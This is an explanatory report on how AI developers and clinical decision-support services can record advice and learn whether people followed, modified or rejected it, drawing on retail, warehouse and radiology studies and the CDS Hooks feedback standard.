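# Finding out what happened to AI advice that people carried out themselves

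## What developers cannot see when people act on AI advice

Much of the advice people get from AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude is about things they will then do outside the conversation, such as taking a medicine, moving savings or changing a setting on a server. In spring 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, drew a random sample of one million Claude conversations and kept about 639,000 from distinct users. Roughly 6% of these people wanted guidance on a decision in their own lives. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 27% of the guidance conversations concerned health and wellness, 26% careers and 11% personal finance. Some were about matters as serious as the dose of a medication or the care of an infant.

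Anthropic analyzed only chat transcripts, so it could not see what these people did next, and the company acknowledges that this limits what it can learn about how they acted on the guidance. Out-of-band execution means that a person carries out AI advice with tools or in places that the advising system does not observe. When this happens, the developer has trouble telling advice that worked from advice that only sounded good. It also has little to train the next model on, beyond the reactions of people who have not yet tried the advice.

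### Agents that act and assistants that advise

Some AI systems do receive the result, because they take the action themselves. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes agents as systems that work over many turns, "calling tools, modifying state, and adapting based on intermediate results". An agent that restarts a server receives the server's response as its next input.

Microsoft offers an agent of this kind for its cloud computing service, Azure. The agent diagnoses a fault, picks an action, checks that it has permission, carries the action out and then checks whether the fault has gone. In Microsoft's worked example, memory use on a web service climbs to 94% in the early hours of the morning. The agent proposes a restart, an engineer clicks to approve it, and the agent restarts the service and finds memory use at 42%. The log then contains the exact operation, the time,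 the diagnosis that prompted it and the result. When an engineer applies the fix by hand, Microsoft's comparison table describes the audit trail as "Hope someone documented what they did". Microsoft is promoting its own product here, and an IT department with a working change process keeps better records than that. Still, an engineer has to do extra work to create a record that the agent creates automatically.

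Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has an operations agent that studies past incidents and posts recommendations to a backlog page for staff to carry out. AWS's *Proactive incident prevention* lists three buttons staff can use to respond: Keep, Discard and Implemented. The agent uses Implemented responses to measure how well its recommendations work. If nobody clicks a button, the agent may drop a recommendation after about six weeks, as long as no new incident has occurred that the change would have prevented. If an engineer makes a change that works but forgets to click Implemented, incidents of that type stop and the recommendation becomes eligible for removal, just as an irrelevant one would.

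On 25 August 2026, the AWS agent gained permission to make changes itself (Takayama, 2026, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*). AWS says the agent now proposes an exact operation with rollback steps, waits for approval, and then confirms that the issue is resolved. A person still decides whether to go ahead, but the action passes through the system, so the system has a record of it.

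Agents that can act for the user will reduce the problem in IT operations but not end it. Microsoft's agent starts with read-only permission, and it refuses every delete command and sends the user to the Azure portal. In medicine or diet, a chat assistant usually cannot carry out its advice itself.

In an invented example, a company that runs a few hundred database servers gives its operations engineers an assistant, which a software firm has built on another company's model. The assistant can read only what an engineer pastes into it. One night the orders database starts refusing new connections. An engineer pastes in the error messages, and the assistant advises raising the connection limit from 200 to 400 and restarting the server. The engineer thinks 400 is too many for the machine's memory, so they open a terminal, set the limit to 300 and restart. Orders resume, and the engineer closes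 the chat without writing anything more. Two days later the server runs out of memory, and orders stop for forty minutes.

### The chain from advice to outcome

That case involved advice, a decision, an action and an outcome. The advice record stores what the assistant recommended, to whom, when, which model version it used and what information it had. An action record is any trace of what the engineer did, such as a change ticket or an entry in the server's audit log. An outcome record is any trace of what followed, which in this case was the recovery and then the outage. The decision to use 300 instead of 400 left no record of its own.

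Advice can fail before anyone acts on it, when people decide what to do, because they do not always get from a conversation what the model could have given them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, some with an AI model and others with any source they liked. The models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, and newer ones may do better. The gap between the two results matters more than either figure, because a developer who tested only the model would have badly misjudged what its users decided. Neither standard benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted the failure.

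People usually leave the chat after they decide what to do. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) reviewed 317 logged conversations from a company database and found 67 episodes in which someone was considering a purchase. In 52 of them, the assistant suggested products, places to buy or ways to choose. In 47 follow-up messages, no user reported completing a purchase, committing to buy or deciding not to buy. The sample is small and selected, so it cannot show how often people buy what an assistant recommends, but it does show that chat logs may contain little information about whether they did.

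*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) examines the same gap by following people's web browsing after an assistant had named a brand. Users who had shown no recent interest in the brand went on to search engines, the brand's site and retailers. Analytics tools that credit a visit to the last click attributed almost none of this traffic to the assistant. Even this browsing data showed visits to product pages but not sales.

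After someone acts on advice, delays and other possible causes make it hard to tell what the advice did. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that the results of financial, dietary or career advice may arrive late, and that a failed job application or business decision has many possible causes besides the assistant. The database case has the same problem over a shorter period. The memory may have run out because of the higher connection limit or because of a heavy nightly report that another team had just switched on.

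Lastly, somebody has to report the outcome to the developer. Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It wrote that it could not directly confirm harm because it had only snapshots of each person's use. It did find some users who regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, but only because they returned to the chat and told Claude. People who return to complain or say thank you may differ from those who never return, and this is one source of the problem that statisticians call selective labels.

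### Followed, modified, harmful

A developer who wants to learn from the database case needs to know whether the engineer followed the advice, whether they modified it, and whether it did harm.

The server's audit log shows a higher connection limit and a restart, so on a loose reading the engineer followed the advice. Only someone who knows that the AI recommended 400 connections and the engineer set 300 can see the modification. Neither fact shows whether the change did harm. It may have caused the outage, or choosing 300 may have postponed an outage that 400 would have caused the same night. Leaving the limit at 200 would also have done harm, since the database was already rejecting orders.

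Evidence from other fields suggests that partial following is common enough to matter. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, found that participants took up AI advice partially and selectively, so "accepted" and "rejected" were poor descriptions of their behaviour. Two general-purpose models given identical information could give materially different advice, and a good part of that difference passed into people's portfolios even when they did not follow the advice fully. Recording adherence (the degree to which the action agrees with the advice) as yes or no would miss that influence. The advice also changed how much risk people took, but there was no detectable improvement in risk-adjusted performance, so the experiment did not show that the advice made people better off.

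Ignoring advice can be the right choice. Hospital software warns clinicians when an order looks dangerous and records when they override the warning, which they often do. The studies in the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* counted some overrides as appropriate, for instance when the patient had already tolerated the drug. A developer who treated every override as a failure by the clinician or the software would misjudge such cases.

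User ratings are easy to collect, but they are only a proxy for the outcome of advice, and their meaning depends on when users give them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Anthropic found that those with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions got more approval than the baseline. Approval fell below the baseline where there were signs that the user had acted on a distorted value judgement or done something they would not otherwise have done. However, users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. People who give ratings may not represent other users, but the lower approval in some conversations where users had already acted is reason enough to distrust ratings given before the user acts.

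*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that system behaviour, patterns of use and user outcomes can inform one another but "are not interchangeable".

### Who holds which record

Several organisations may stand between a model and the person who takes its advice. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish the developer that produces a model, the host that runs it, and the application developer that builds the product people use. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT, but Duolingo built a language-learning product on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft hosts a model that the French company Mistral developed. The application developer receives the usage data, and the host also processes it, although users and application developers often expect the host not to look at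 it.

Two more parties matter for advice that people carry out themselves: the organisation that deploys the product, and the user.

| Party | In the database case | Usually holds | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the model | The model version; the conversation, if it also runs the service | The action and the outcome |
| Application maker | The software firm | Prompts, answers and clicks inside the product | Anything the user does in other tools |
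| Deploying organisation | The company with the servers | Change tickets, server logs, outage reports | The reasons for a change, and often the chat behind it |
| User | The engineer | What they read, decided and did, and why | Results that appear later or reach someone else |

A model's developer may see less than the table suggests. Amazon Bedrock is a service through which AWS customers use models from various developers, and AWS's *Data retention* states that Bedrock does not currently share customers' content with those developers. This holds even for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic requires human review of prompts and answers as a condition of access to that model, but AWS does the reviewing and stores the material for up to 30 days. Anthropic may therefore have no record of the advice its model gave through Bedrock, or of what the customer's staff did with it. For models that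 permit it, customers can also choose a mode in which AWS stores nothing. Developers of models with downloadable weights may see even less, since a company can run those models on its own machines.

In the database case, the software firm has a conversation that ends with the number 400. The company has a log of the limit changing from 200 to 300, and an outage ticket from two days later. The log contains no reference to the assistant. The engineer could connect these records only while still remembering what happened.

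Outsiders have even less information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that data on where and how organisations deploy models is limited, and that researchers often reconstruct it from voluntary self-reports, surveys and public registries. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found that usage and impact after deployment were among the most opaque subjects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the index changed both its indicators and its set of companies between those years. A company with a low score may also know more than it publishes.

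### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026) collects the complaints of people who try to monitor AI systems in use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as NIST AI 800-4 after its staff held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers.

One barrier was missing ground truth, meaning reliable answers for checking a model's output. Once a system is in use, ground-truth labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to a paper in the review. To label the advice in the database case as right or wrong, someone would have to work out what 400 connections would have done to that server. Long-term tracking was another barrier. Some kinds of performance show up only over months of observation, which requires extra logging and funding.

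Participants also had trouble with logs scattered across distributed infrastructure, by which they mainly meant the parts of an AI system itself. When people carry out AI advice themselves, logs are also scattered across the customer's servers and ticketing tools, which the developer doesn't own.

Rao and colleagues found little research into feedback loops between humans and AI, and one workshop participant thought the field was not considering them enough. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected a problem practitioners face every day.

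Developers do not know how others use their models unless a deployer monitors that use, or hears about it from a customer, and passes the information on, according to the 2024 edition of the transparency index, cited in the NIST publication. The law can prevent a company from sharing activity logs without consent, because they may contain personal data. Privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Employees sometimes put work questions to an AI service through a personal account, which leaves the employer with a record of the action but not of the advice. Participants also wanted clearer ways to report incidents.

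This evidence comes from practitioners' accounts and a reading of papers, so it identifies obstacles but doesn't measure how common they are. NIST also limited its scope to AI systems and the components that interact with them directly. That excludes places where people carry out advice themselves, such as an engineer's terminal or a patient's kitchen, so a developer whose product only gives advice will probably face more obstacles than NIST lists.

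## Recording the advice and deciding what counts as following it

Recording the advice is the only step in tracing its outcome that the company running an assistant can complete alone. The company has to record it when the assistant answers, because months later the model, its instructions and the data it looked up may all have changed.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented bank whose AI assistant answers customers' questions about mortgages. One customer follows its guidance, then learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage is unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model gave the answer, which prompt template and settings were active, and whether engineers had applied an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues write that many current deployments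 scatter this information across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. Asking the bank's current model the same question would not settle the matter, because a different version, template, setting or fix could have changed the answer.

### What to store

Finding out whether someone followed the advice takes a few more details. Suppose the company in the database case also has a reporting server, where reports for the largest customers keep failing. On Monday at 10:00 the assistant advises an engineer to raise the time limit for each report from 100 seconds to 200, within 24 hours. A usable advice record would look like this:

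| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A code unique to this recommendation |
| Exact text | The answer as the engineer saw it |
| Model version | The model release, its instructions and its settings |
| Information the model had | The error log the engineer pasted in, and any documents the assistant retrieved |
| Recommended action | Report time limit: from 100 to 200 seconds, by Tuesday 10:00 |
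| Expected result | Reports for the largest customers finish |
| Date to check | The following Monday |

If the engineer copies the advice's identifier into the change ticket, others can later see which advice led to the change. Hospital software that uses the CDS Hooks standard can attach an identifier to each card of advice, and some programmers label AI-written code for a similar reason. Storing the inputs helps explain advice that turns out to be wrong, because the engineer may have pasted in an old log. Recording the expected result in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering measure of success afterwards.

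Few companies can copy a ready-made format for recording AI advice. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in AI applications, describes recording the model version, prompt, retrieved documents and configuration behind each output as an emerging practice with no standard schema.

Some advice is too vague to record in the "recommended action" field. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) gives the example of telling a user to observe for several days and then adjust a parameter "appropriately". Nobody could tell whether the user had followed that advice. Under the paper's rule, advice about a parameter should name an action and at least one anchor, such as a value, a time window or a condition for checking again. The rule is sensible, but the paper did not measure whether applying it improves an assistant's answers.

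Companies also need to record advice to do nothing. Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab's *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who received automatic recommendations about ordering stock. They postponed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it had recommended no order. A company that stored only recommendations to order would miss the rushed orders. *ACT, WAIT, or EXPERIMENT* (2026), a framework for setting retail prices, has a useful convention for this. When the evidence is too weak to recommend a price, the system issues a reason and a date for the next review.

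### Splitting a conversation into separate recommendations

A long chat may contain a dozen suggestions among explanations, questions and sympathy. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) includes rules for picking out the advice. A statement counts only if it states or implies an action for the listener to take, so "If I were you, I would raise it" would qualify but a general remark about time limits would not. Annotators split any sentence that mixes advice with a question or a personal experience into separate parts.

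Radiologists' reports have much the same problem, since a recommendation for another scan can sit inside paragraphs of findings. In *Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance*, White, Aronson and colleagues (2022) extracted 598 recommendations from 532 reports on patients of a Boston primary care practice. They broke each one into an action and any time frame or condition attached to it. Nearly 62% had no time frame, and about a quarter were conditional, such as a recommendation to repeat a scan in a year if the patient smokes.

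Scoring each report as a whole would have hidden partial compliance. Sixty-four reports recommended more than one action, and a patient who had the second scan but never saw the specialist followed only part of the advice. Ignoring a recommendation's conditions would cause a different error, because a non-smoker who skipped a scan recommended only for smokers would be wrongly counted as going against the advice.

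Developers can avoid some of this work by making the assistant fill in a form when it gives the advice. Guenette, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Assessment of an Information Technology Intervention to Improve the Clarity*, studied a hospital tool that required radiologists to enter a time frame, a type of scan and a reason. The share of recommendations containing all three rose from 14% before the hospital introduced the tool to 46% a year after the study's first post-launch sample. Other changes may have contributed, since the study had no control group and radiologists could choose whether to use the tool. Vague wording in the reports did not decline significantly. Of the 124 complete recommendations that radiologists filed through the tool in the last sample, only 56 were also complete in the report's text. An assistant could similarly enter precise advice in the database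 but show the user more tentative wording, so developers have good reason to store both.

The boundaries of a conversation also matter, because one chat can cover several subjects. In Tannenbaum's 67 purchase episodes, 23 of the conversations contained a later message from the user, but only 18 contained one about the same purchase. Anyone who treated each chat as a single unit would have mistaken the later messages in the other five for reactions to the advice.

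Splitting can also go too far. If an assistant advises copying a database to a new server and then switching off the old one, an engineer who carries out only the second step is worse off than one who ignores both. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study this danger mathematically. They describe what people actually do as a mixture:

π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

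When advice covers a series of decisions, a person's adherence can be modelled as a number from 0 (they never follow the advice and keep to their existing practice) to 1 (they always follow it). In this model, even rare departures from the advice can provably lead to results far worse than either full adherence or the old practice. Steps that depend on one another therefore need separate, linked entries in the record.

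### The possible answers

Once each recommendation has its own entry, someone has to record what became of it. Seven answers cover most cases.

| Answer | When to use it | Example from the reporting server |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | The person did what the assistant advised, in time | The engineer sets 200 on Monday |
| Followed late | The person did it after the deadline | The engineer sets 200 on Thursday |
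| Modified | The person took the same kind of action with a different value or scope | The engineer sets 150 |
| Replaced by another action | The person pursued the same aim in another way | The engineer breaks large reports into smaller ones |
| Rejected | There is evidence that someone decided against the advice | A note on the ticket gives a reason for leaving the limit alone |
| Not applicable | A condition did not hold, or the need had gone | A colleague had already raised the limit |
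| Unknown | Nobody has established what happened | There is no ticket, log entry or reply |

Public bodies that issue safety recommendations have used lists like this for decades. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has issued more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967. The NTSB's *Status Explanation* has separate codes for acceptable action, acceptable alternative action and recommendations that no longer apply. Every new recommendation starts as "Open--Await Response", and the board uses another code to close those that never receive a reply.

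Other agencies merge some of these answers and lose information. The US Chemical Safety Board uses a single code for unacceptable action and no response, according to its *Recommendation Statuses*. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had closed 380 of 3,099 recommendations to the Defense Department as "not implemented" by September 2009. That category covers both recommendations the department refused and ones that circumstances had made invalid, so the total cannot show how often it refused.

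"Unknown" should never count as "rejected", because the resulting error can be large. In the radiology study, White and colleagues counted a recommendation as closed if someone had carried it out or if the records gave an accepted reason for not doing so. They first searched only the structured data on tests and appointments and found that 410 of 593 recommendations (69.1%) were closed. They then read the full medical records for the other 183 and found another 108 closed, which raised the rate to 87.4%.

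In 27 of the 108 cases the patient had received the recommended follow-up, and in 28 the doctor had taken a different action. Doctors had judged another 45 recommendations unnecessary, 25 of them because of a condition in the recommendation itself. Four patients had died or refused, and in four cases the radiologist had not recommended any follow-up. Documented refusals by a doctor or patient therefore made up at most 24 of the 183. Of the 75 recommendations that stayed open, everyone had agreed to 43, but nobody had ordered or scheduled the follow-up.

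The error would also have been larger for conditional recommendations than for unconditional ones. The study's figures imply that the structured data alone would have shown about 52% of conditional recommendations closed, against 77% of unconditional ones. The full review found 82% and 90%, so most of the gap in the structured data came from differences in where doctors wrote things down.

It is easy to make the same mistake with chat logs. Tannenbaum coded a missing decision as "not observed", never as a refusal to buy. A polite reply is also weak evidence. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* includes a rule that "OK" may mean only that the user received the message.

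### One change, scored three ways

On Wednesday at 10:00, two days after the advice, the engineer sets the report time limit to 150 seconds.

If the engineer raised the limit but didn't match the advice exactly, the advice counts as not followed under a yes/no rule that requires an exact match, but as followed under a looser rule that requires only raising the limit. Either rule can be reasonable, but an adherence rate means little unless the developer states which one they used.

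A distance measure keeps more of the information. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, compared managers' prices with a computer's recommendations at the fashion retailer Zara, using both an exact-match rule and the relative distance between the two prices. For the time limit, the distance is:

|150 − 200| / 200 = 0.25

The engineer set the limit to 150 when the advice was 200, a deviation of 25%. Setting it to 250 would also have been a 25% deviation, but overshooting may carry quite different risks, so the direction belongs in the record too. The starting value also matters. The limit started at 100, so the engineer made half of the recommended change. Had it started at 140, setting it to 150 would have been only a sixth of the recommended change, but the deviation would still have been 25%.

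A time window makes it possible to record whether the person acted late. White and colleagues allowed a margin of one third on either side of the radiologist's time frame. The same margin would extend the engineer's 24 hours to 32, so a change made after 48 hours would still be late. If the assistant had given no deadline, nobody could score the delay. Timing does not prove that the advice caused the action. One patient whose radiologist had recommended a repeat X-ray in four to six weeks had one after a week because they arrived at the emergency department with chest pain and fever.

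The most complete description is that the engineer modified the advice and acted late. A developer who records the actual value and time, as well as the label, can apply a different rule later.

### What deviations revealed in warehouses and shops

At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm told warehouse workers which items to pack, in what order and in which box. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some of them had better information than the algorithm. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet explain that the algorithm did not account for items that fold or compress, so workers could sometimes use a smaller box. Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that other workers moved to a larger box because the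 prescribed packing was too complicated, for instance when an order had many items or odd shapes.

Sun and colleagues built a new algorithm that predicted which packages workers would move to larger boxes, and recommended a larger box for those packages from the start. They then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), in another summary of the same experiment, report that it included 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018. Among the packages that the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

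Random assignment makes this good evidence that the new advice saved time. The rise in adherence is harder to interpret, because the same choice of a larger box would count as deviating under the old algorithm but could count as complying under the new one. Comparing adherence across versions of an AI model has the same problem, so the advice record has to include the model version.

In theory, an algorithm can learn more when users deviate from its advice than when they follow it. *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) models a recommender that lacks information about part of what makes a choice good for its users. When a user departs from a straightforward recommendation, the range of possible values for that part shrinks by at least half. This result depends on users knowing the missing part and choosing well, since the recommender could otherwise learn their mistakes.

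Zara's managers seem to have been an example of that. The company's software recommended clearance prices every week, and managers could override them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed 374,366 price decisions from seven sales campaigns, beginning in the winter of 2010. In that first campaign, managers accepted the exact recommended price 61.0% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% of the time in countries with franchises. They often cut prices when the software recommended leaving them unchanged. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut managers chose was 19.9%.

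Before the software arrived, managers had cut prices when stock looked likely to outlast the sale. The software was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Managers departed from its prices more often, and by larger amounts, when a product was going to take longer to sell out, which fits their old habit. An earlier pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%, so Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca had some reason to treat these deviations as errors. But they could not tell whether managers who accepted a price already had it in mind, so an acceptance rate of 61% does not mean that the software changed 61% of decisions.

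Zara later added a revenue measure to the screen that managers used, which had no significant effect on adherence. When it added the manager's own figure from the previous year for comparison, adherence in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries with Zara's own stores. Zara made the change everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the least compliant quarter of franchise managers and fell by 4.7 points among the most compliant quarter, though some of both changes could be extreme scores moving back towards the average.

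The same set of overrides can also reflect both knowledge and error. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car parts retailer, where merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71.24% of the time and profitability fell by 5.77%. The losses came from products in decline, while overriding raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, probably because the tool had little sales history for them.

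## Clinical decision support: how hospital software reports back

Zara and Alibaba could compare advice with action because each ran the software and held the records of what staff did. In a hospital, the advice may come from one company's program while the clinician's order is stored in another company's record system. HL7, an organisation that writes standards for exchanging health data, publishes a standard called *CDS Hooks*, which includes a message format for sending a clinician's response back to the program that gave the advice. CDS stands for clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts or recommendations about a particular patient.

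CDS Hooks separates the hospital's record system, which it calls the client, from the program that gives advice, which it calls the service. A hook is a moment in the clinician's work, such as opening a patient's chart or signing an order, when the record system sends the service a request. The request identifies the user and the patient, and includes a code for that particular call and whatever medical data the two sides have agreed to share. The service replies with cards, which are short messages for the clinician to read. A card can include suggestions, usually shown as buttons, that make a change such as lowering a dose.

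In an invented example, a doctor drafts a prescription for metformin, a diabetes drug, at 1,000 mg twice a day. The service receives the draft and a recent blood test showing reduced kidney function. It returns a card with a button that changes the dose to 500 mg twice a day.

### From the card to the feedback message

Before sending the card, the service gives it an identifier, a long code that no other card will share. It gives the suggested dose an identifier of its own. When the doctor clicks the button, the record system sends a message to the service's web address with "/feedback" added to the end. This kind of request, which delivers data instead of asking for it, is known as a POST. The message might look like this:

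```json
{
  "feedback": [
    {
      "card": "c3a9e1d4-52b7-4f60-9a18-0d6f7be24c15",
      "outcome": "accepted",
      "acceptedSuggestions": [
        { "id": "18f2b6a0-7c3d-4e95-b1aa-93d40e6c5f72" }
      ],
      "outcomeTimestamp": "2026-11-16T10:05:12Z"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first code identifies the card and the second identifies the button the doctor clicked. The timestamp records when the doctor clicked the button, not when they signed the order.

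If the doctor dismisses the card instead, the message gives the outcome as "overridden" and omits the list of accepted suggestions, but it may include a reason. The service can attach a list of possible reasons to the card, such as "Patient refused". The record system should show these to the doctor, and it can add its own reasons and a comment box. The doctor may be able to dismiss the card without giving a reason, in which case the message shows only that someone dismissed it. HL7 has no standard list of reasons, so a developer whose service runs in twenty hospitals may receive twenty sets of codes.

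The message doesn't contain the patient, the drug, the dose or the wording of the card. The service's developer can tell what a clinician accepted or dismissed only if the service stored an advice record under the card's identifier when it sent the card.

### What the message leaves out

The CDS Hooks standard lets a service offer a feedback address (MAY) and recommends, but doesn't require, that a client be able to send feedback (SHOULD). A hospital's record system can therefore follow the standard and never send a feedback message. The identifiers are optional too, and if either the card or the suggestion lacks one, the client doesn't report an acceptance.

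The client also sends nothing when a clinician ignores a card, partly because the clinician might still act on it later, according to HL7. But the service cannot distinguish an ignored card from one that nobody saw. Clients decide whether to display a card, and they should remove old cards when a new hook calls the same service.

This makes even a simple acceptance rate uncertain. Suppose a service returns 1,000 cards, then receives 300 messages marked "accepted" and 200 marked "overridden". Clinicians accepted 60% of the cards that produced a message, but 30% of all the cards. The 60% figure describes clinicians' behaviour better if the record system never displayed the other 500 cards, while the 30% figure is better if clinicians saw all 500 and did not respond. The developer cannot tell from the feedback messages which happened, so they have to ask the hospital for its display logs, if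 it keeps them.

There is also no value for "modified", so if the doctor clicks the button for 500 mg twice a day, changes the order to once a day and signs it, the service still receives "accepted". The table shows what the service would receive in this and other cases, assuming both sides support feedback.

| What the doctor does | What the service receives |
|---|---|
| Clicks the suggestion and signs the order | Accepted |
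| Clicks the suggestion, changes the dose to once a day, then signs | Accepted |
| Clicks the suggestion, then abandons the prescription | Accepted |
| Dismisses the card and signs for 1,000 mg twice a day | Overridden |
| Dismisses the card, then types in 500 mg twice a day by hand | Overridden |
| Types in 500 mg twice a day without touching the card | Nothing |
| Reads the card, disagrees and leaves it on the screen | Nothing |

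"Accepted" and "overridden" describe what happened to the card, which may not match what the doctor prescribed. A developer cannot derive the seven answers from the previous section from these two values. "Accepted" can mean the advice was followed, modified or abandoned. "Overridden" can mean it was rejected, not applicable, replaced by another action, or followed exactly by a doctor who preferred to type the order.

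A card that contains only text can't be reported as accepted, because an "accepted" message has to list at least one accepted suggestion. If the metformin card had read "Kidney function is reduced; consider a lower dose", with no button, the doctor could have followed it exactly and the service would have received nothing. This matters for AI assistants built on language models, which tend to give advice in prose. Turning a recommendation into a button with a specific dose makes it reportable, but also makes it easier to accept without much thought.

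A service can also propose changes that the record system may apply automatically, without showing the clinician a card. Feedback messages require a card identifier, which these changes lack, so they cannot report whether the record system applied the changes.

Counting messages can also overstate how many cards received feedback, because a client may send feedback about the same card more than once. A developer should group messages by card before calculating anything and keep all the timestamps, in case the clinician dismissed the card and later accepted it.

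### Attempts to get more back

An earlier version of CDS Hooks had an analytics endpoint, a web address where clients could report what users did. In *Hook-response*, a post on a developers' forum, Cardon (2019) wrote that the specification seemed to offer no way to tell a service that someone had applied its suggestion, and asked whether anyone had discussed adding one. Another developer, Dennis Patterson, replied that the endpoint was removed during HL7's May 2018 ballot, the round of voting on a new version, and that he had heard services weren't using the data. This is one developer's second-hand account, but nobody in the discussion disputed it.

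Isaac Vetter, another participant, explained in June 2019 that hospitals typically sent results to services in periodic reports instead of immediately. A monthly report arrives later than a message sent when the doctor clicks, but it can include the final dose because the hospital can prepare it after doctors have signed or abandoned their orders.

The feedback message later replaced the endpoint, and developers soon asked for more detail. Strickland (2021), in *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request*, described services that suggest a broad category of follow-up and let the clinician choose a specific one. The service then receives the identifier of its broad suggestion but not the clinician's choice. Strickland proposed an optional field for the specific action. Vetter questioned whether services should give such generic advice at all, since it interrupts clinicians and leaves them to do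 the rest of the work.

Vetter's objection is reasonable when a service could have been more specific. It doesn't cover a clinician who receives a precise suggestion and improves on it, as the doctor may have done by prescribing metformin once a day. Those corrections are probably the most useful feedback a developer could get, because they record both the disagreement and the clinician's alternative.

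The ballot draft of version 3.0 of HL7's *CDS Hooks* doesn't add the missing value. The outcome must still be "accepted" or "overridden". The draft makes this a formal rule that software can check automatically, along with a rule that an acceptance must list the accepted suggestions. Any override reason must contain a code, a comment or both. These rules should reduce malformed messages, but they don't give the service any new information about the prescription. HL7 is still revising the draft, so the final version could differ.

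A hospital and a developer can already agree to add the missing information. CDS Hooks reserves a field called "extension" for custom data, and the draft of version 3.0 lists places for it both in each feedback entry and beside each accepted suggestion. The standard allows several messages about one card, so in the metformin case they could agree that the record system will send a second message after the doctor signs, with the signed dose in an extension. However, the developer would have to negotiate this with each hospital or record system vendor, and other services would not understand the field.

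Later requests from the hospital can also show what happened to the advice, without a feedback message. The service loses access to the patient's record soon after it replies, because the record system should cancel its temporary permission when the exchange ends. However, the hospital can call the service again when the doctor signs the order or when the patient returns. That request can include draft orders or the patient's prescriptions, so the service can compare the current dose with the one it recommended. This would reveal the change to once a day, and would also detect recommended doses that doctors typed by hand. It works only if the service requests the medication data, the hospital agrees to share it, and the patient comes back to a hospital that uses the same service.

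### One prescription, from click to tablet

Even a perfect report of the signed order would not show that the patient took the drug. Each later step leaves a different record, usually with a different organisation.

| Step | Record | Usual holder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor clicks the suggestion | Feedback message | Advice service | Whether the doctor signed an order, and for what dose |
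| The doctor signs | Signed order | Hospital or clinic | Whether the patient obtained the drug |
| The pharmacy dispenses | Dispensing record and often an insurance claim | Pharmacy and insurer | Whether the patient took it |
| The patient takes the drug | Usually none, apart from the patient's own account | Patient | How much they took, and for how long |
| The patient's blood sugar changes | Laboratory result | Laboratory and clinic | Whether the drug caused the change |

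The record is more complete on a hospital ward, where a nurse gives and documents each dose. When a patient takes a prescription home, the hospital may receive no further information after the order leaves its system.

In the United States, a pharmacy can use RxFill, a message from the standards body NCPDP, to tell the prescriber whether it has dispensed a prescription fully, partly or not at all. The service that recommended the dose doesn't receive this message. For its developer to learn the outcome, the hospital would have to connect the RxFill message to the signed order, connect the order to the card, and pass on the result. The CDS Hooks feedback message covers only the card, because it has no field for an order number.

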